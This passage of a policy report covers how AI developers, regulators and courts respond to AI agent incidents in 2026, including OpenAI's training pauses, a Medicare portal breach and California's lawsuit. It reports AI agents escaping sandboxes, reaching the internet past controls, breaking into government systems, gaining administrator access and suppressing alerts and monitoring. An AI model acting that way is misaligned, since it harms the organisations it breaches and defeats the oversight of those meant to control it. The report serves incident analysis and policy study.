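| Narrow an agent's permissions | Whoever runs the agent | Minutes, if each agent has its own credentials | Some tasks stall |
| Withdraw a version | The developer's managers | Hours to a day for a hosted model | Every user loses the new version |
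| Pause training | The developer's staff or an automatic rule | Minutes for one run, longer for a whole company | Idle computers and delayed research |
| Notify authorities and affected parties | The developer | Hours, if it knows whom to call | Investigators waste time, or police question an innocent user |
| Impose a legal order | A court or regulator | Usually weeks to years | Lawful work stops until someone lifts the order |

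Suppose a response costs *C* whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents harm worth *H* if it is. The response is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is real is greater than *C*/*H*. Blocking a message might cost a user $1 of time and prevent a $10,000 fraud, so it would be justified at any probability above one in 10,000. Suspending a business customer for a day might cost $5,000, so the provider should be more than 50 per cent sure before doing so to prevent the same fraud. Pausing a training run for a day might cost $10 million, but if that would prevent a $10 billion disaster, any probability above one in 1,000 would justify it.

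### Blocking, restricting and withdrawing

Customers can usually rephrase a request that a filter wrongly blocks, but rephrasing doesn't help a customer who has been wrongly suspended, so providers need to offer a quick appeal to a person who can read the evidence. Providers can also start with a temporary suspension while investigators check whether a thief has taken over the account.

Narrowing an agent's permissions lets useful work continue. If the shop's agent from the earlier example starts sending odd emails, the owner can remove its email access and let it keep copying records. In July 2026 OpenAI described a long-running internal model that often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox when earlier models would have stopped. The company paused internal access and later restored part of it.

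Withdrawing a version affects everyone who uses it, and the older version that replaces it may have faults of its own. Restoring the old GPT-4o took about a day. Withdrawal is easier when only staff use the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated the research prototype involved, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access (OpenAI, 2026). Encrypting a model instead of deleting it preserves evidence that investigators may need.

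### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped parts of its research three times between July and September 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first two pauses, and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's report on the third.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Terms for restarting |
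|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | The Hugging Face attack | Frontier models' research runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access | Work outside those runs | A safety check of each workload |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests, other research and customer products | Better-isolated research computers and wider monitoring |
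| 20 September to 1 October | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | The affected run, then all other training, testing and tool use with the most capable models | Work with less capable models | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attempts to break the defences |

Some effects of the August pause lasted longer than its two weeks. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while staff gathered more evidence, from smaller runs, that its models behaved as intended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that work on customer products continued throughout. OpenAI says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gives no figure.

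In September an alert reached a reviewer, but the run was not stopped promptly. An agent that was supposed to have no live internet access sent 18 questions to the chatbot after a successful trial question. OpenAI already had its 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts, and the run was supposed to stop automatically. It didn't, and staff were then unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. An agent that takes one action a second could take 9,000 actions in that time.

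The incident also disproved the assumption in OpenAI's safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The company permanently stopped training that model, even though the training signal had already penalised the behaviour correctly. This was stricter than fixing the gap and continuing the training.

OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days count from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run. It stopped the other work later, so that work was paused for less than 11 days.

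During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to break out of the research environment. They found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in the company's settings, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and says it found no easy route by which agents could reach the internet without its monitors detecting them, which is a weaker claim than finding no route at all. OpenAI itself set the terms for restarting and decided that it had met them.

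A false alarm would have been expensive. If a company rents $10 million of computing a day and can't use it for anything else, an 11-day pause wastes $110 million. Stopping one suspicious run first, as OpenAI did, limits the cost while staff find out how far the problem extends, and gives them less reason to argue about whether an alert is serious enough to act on.

### Anthropic's pause and its abandoned promise

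Anthropic also stopped some work that summer, after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering all training of its most capable models.

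Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a broader promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. The promise appeared in earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* but not in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor and Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

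Anthropic's reason was that a careful developer that stops alone may make the world less safe, because less careful ones then set the pace of development. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In the same article, Chris Painter, METR's policy director, called the change understandable but worried that without a fixed point at which development must stop, danger could build gradually and never set off an alarm.

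The new condition is also weakest in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. If two companies are level and both have promised to pause only when clearly ahead, neither has to stop, however dangerous their models become.

The summer pauses partly support each side. Anthropic paused some work without the old promise in force, so a company may stop even when its policy doesn't require it. But these were short pauses after embarrassing incidents, when continuing unchanged would have damaged the companies' reputations. They are poor evidence of what either company would do if its own tests suggested a grave danger that nobody outside knew about, the fix would take a year, and a competitor was about to overtake the company.

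### The Medicare breach

A 2026 breach in Australia shows how long notification can take. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

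| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
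| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The split is approximate because OpenAI knew by 12 August at the latest, but may have found out earlier and taken longer to report.

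The agent had made the server run commands without a password, read parts of its program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The delay still mattered, because for 83 days the agency had no warning of a weakness that an attacker could also have found.

Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay. OpenAI found the breach only by looking back over billions of training and evaluation runs. The monitoring it expanded in August might have caught the break-in the same day, and an Australian government website could have shown up on even a daily list of the outside systems that agents contacted. Services Australia also missed the break-in, though an alarm for new files on a server that only publishes statistics might have caught the test file. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would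 examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The second delay needed a different remedy, because OpenAI already had the information. It could have sent a short warning as soon as it documented the breach, then followed up with details. Instead, it emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where the message waited almost 36 hours for a daily check, although the agency had a security centre that worked around the clock. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that Services Australia told the country's national cyber security centre only on 15 September. A phone call to that centre, and a list of such contacts for every country, would have avoided much of the delay.

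A provisional warning that turns out to be mistaken does far less harm than leaving a real weakness open for a month. OpenAI did have many cases to sort through. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Wrong warnings would also have taken those organisations days of work to check, since Services Australia needed until 15 September to confirm a real one.

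### Duties to report incidents

The EU's code of practice and the laws of California and New York all set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They differ in which incidents count as serious and who receives the report.

| Rules | What counts | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
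| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the urgent cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A definition close to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

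Under California's law, a model's deception is a reportable incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The European code has the most detailed follow-up process. It asks developers to send further reports at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay.

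If OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before its email. Europe's five-day deadline would have required one 24 days before the email, and California's 15-day deadline 14 days before. None would have shortened the delay before discovery, because they all run from when the developer learns of the incident. A developer that discovers incidents late because of poor monitoring can still meet every deadline.

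On the published facts, these rules might not have required a report. The breach was outside the EU, New York's law had not taken effect, and nobody died or was injured, so most of California's definition did not apply. Even if a report had been made to California's emergency office, it would not have gone to Services Australia. Protecting victims requires a separate duty to warn the organisation whose systems an agent has entered, whether or not the damage looks catastrophic.

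OpenAI supports closing part of the gap. In *Pacing our model development*, it asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, which would help them notice incidents sooner. In September it also introduced a voluntary reporting scheme, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published its first six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. These reports can cover near misses that fall below the legal thresholds, but OpenAI can change the scheme at any time.

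Deciding when to report a user to the police is harder, because the evidence is a private conversation and the user may only be writing a story. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentions a lawsuit in which British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person responsible for a mass school shooting. A high threshold for reporting would spare many innocent people a police visit but miss some attackers. A trained reviewer can reduce both needless reports and missed attackers by looking for a named target, a date or access to a weapon.

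### The European Commission's powers

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a provider of general-purpose models. If the documents aren't enough, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

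The fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider that gives misleading answers or refuses access for a test.

The Commission could begin imposing these fines only on 2 August 2026, and it is unclear whether it has used any of the powers since. Its first step would probably be a request for documents, which outsiders may not hear about. The process suits cases where a provider's safeguards have been weak for months, but it would be too slow to stop an agent in the middle of an attack. Recalling a model from the market also can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

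### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, almost four months after the company announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without enough safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about safety. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed testing environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

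According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing was a *public nuisance*, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Both claims rest on general laws older than SB 53, so Bonta doesn't have to show that the attack met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

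Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint cites the breach of Australian government websites and cases in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. It also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

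The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted the 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named OpenAI companies would owe only $400,000 between them. If it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, the total could be far larger. The court-ordered changes matter most for safety because they could bind OpenAI, unlike its voluntary pauses.

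OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new reporting framework, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. OpenAI did disclose a great deal in the published reports, and Anthropic's misconfigured tests support his claim that the problem is wider. Neither point addresses the allegation that OpenAI ran the tests knowing its safeguards were inadequate. The warnings that staff saw in May and June are likely to be important evidence on that question. When IBTimes UK reported on the filing, no court had ruled on either claim.
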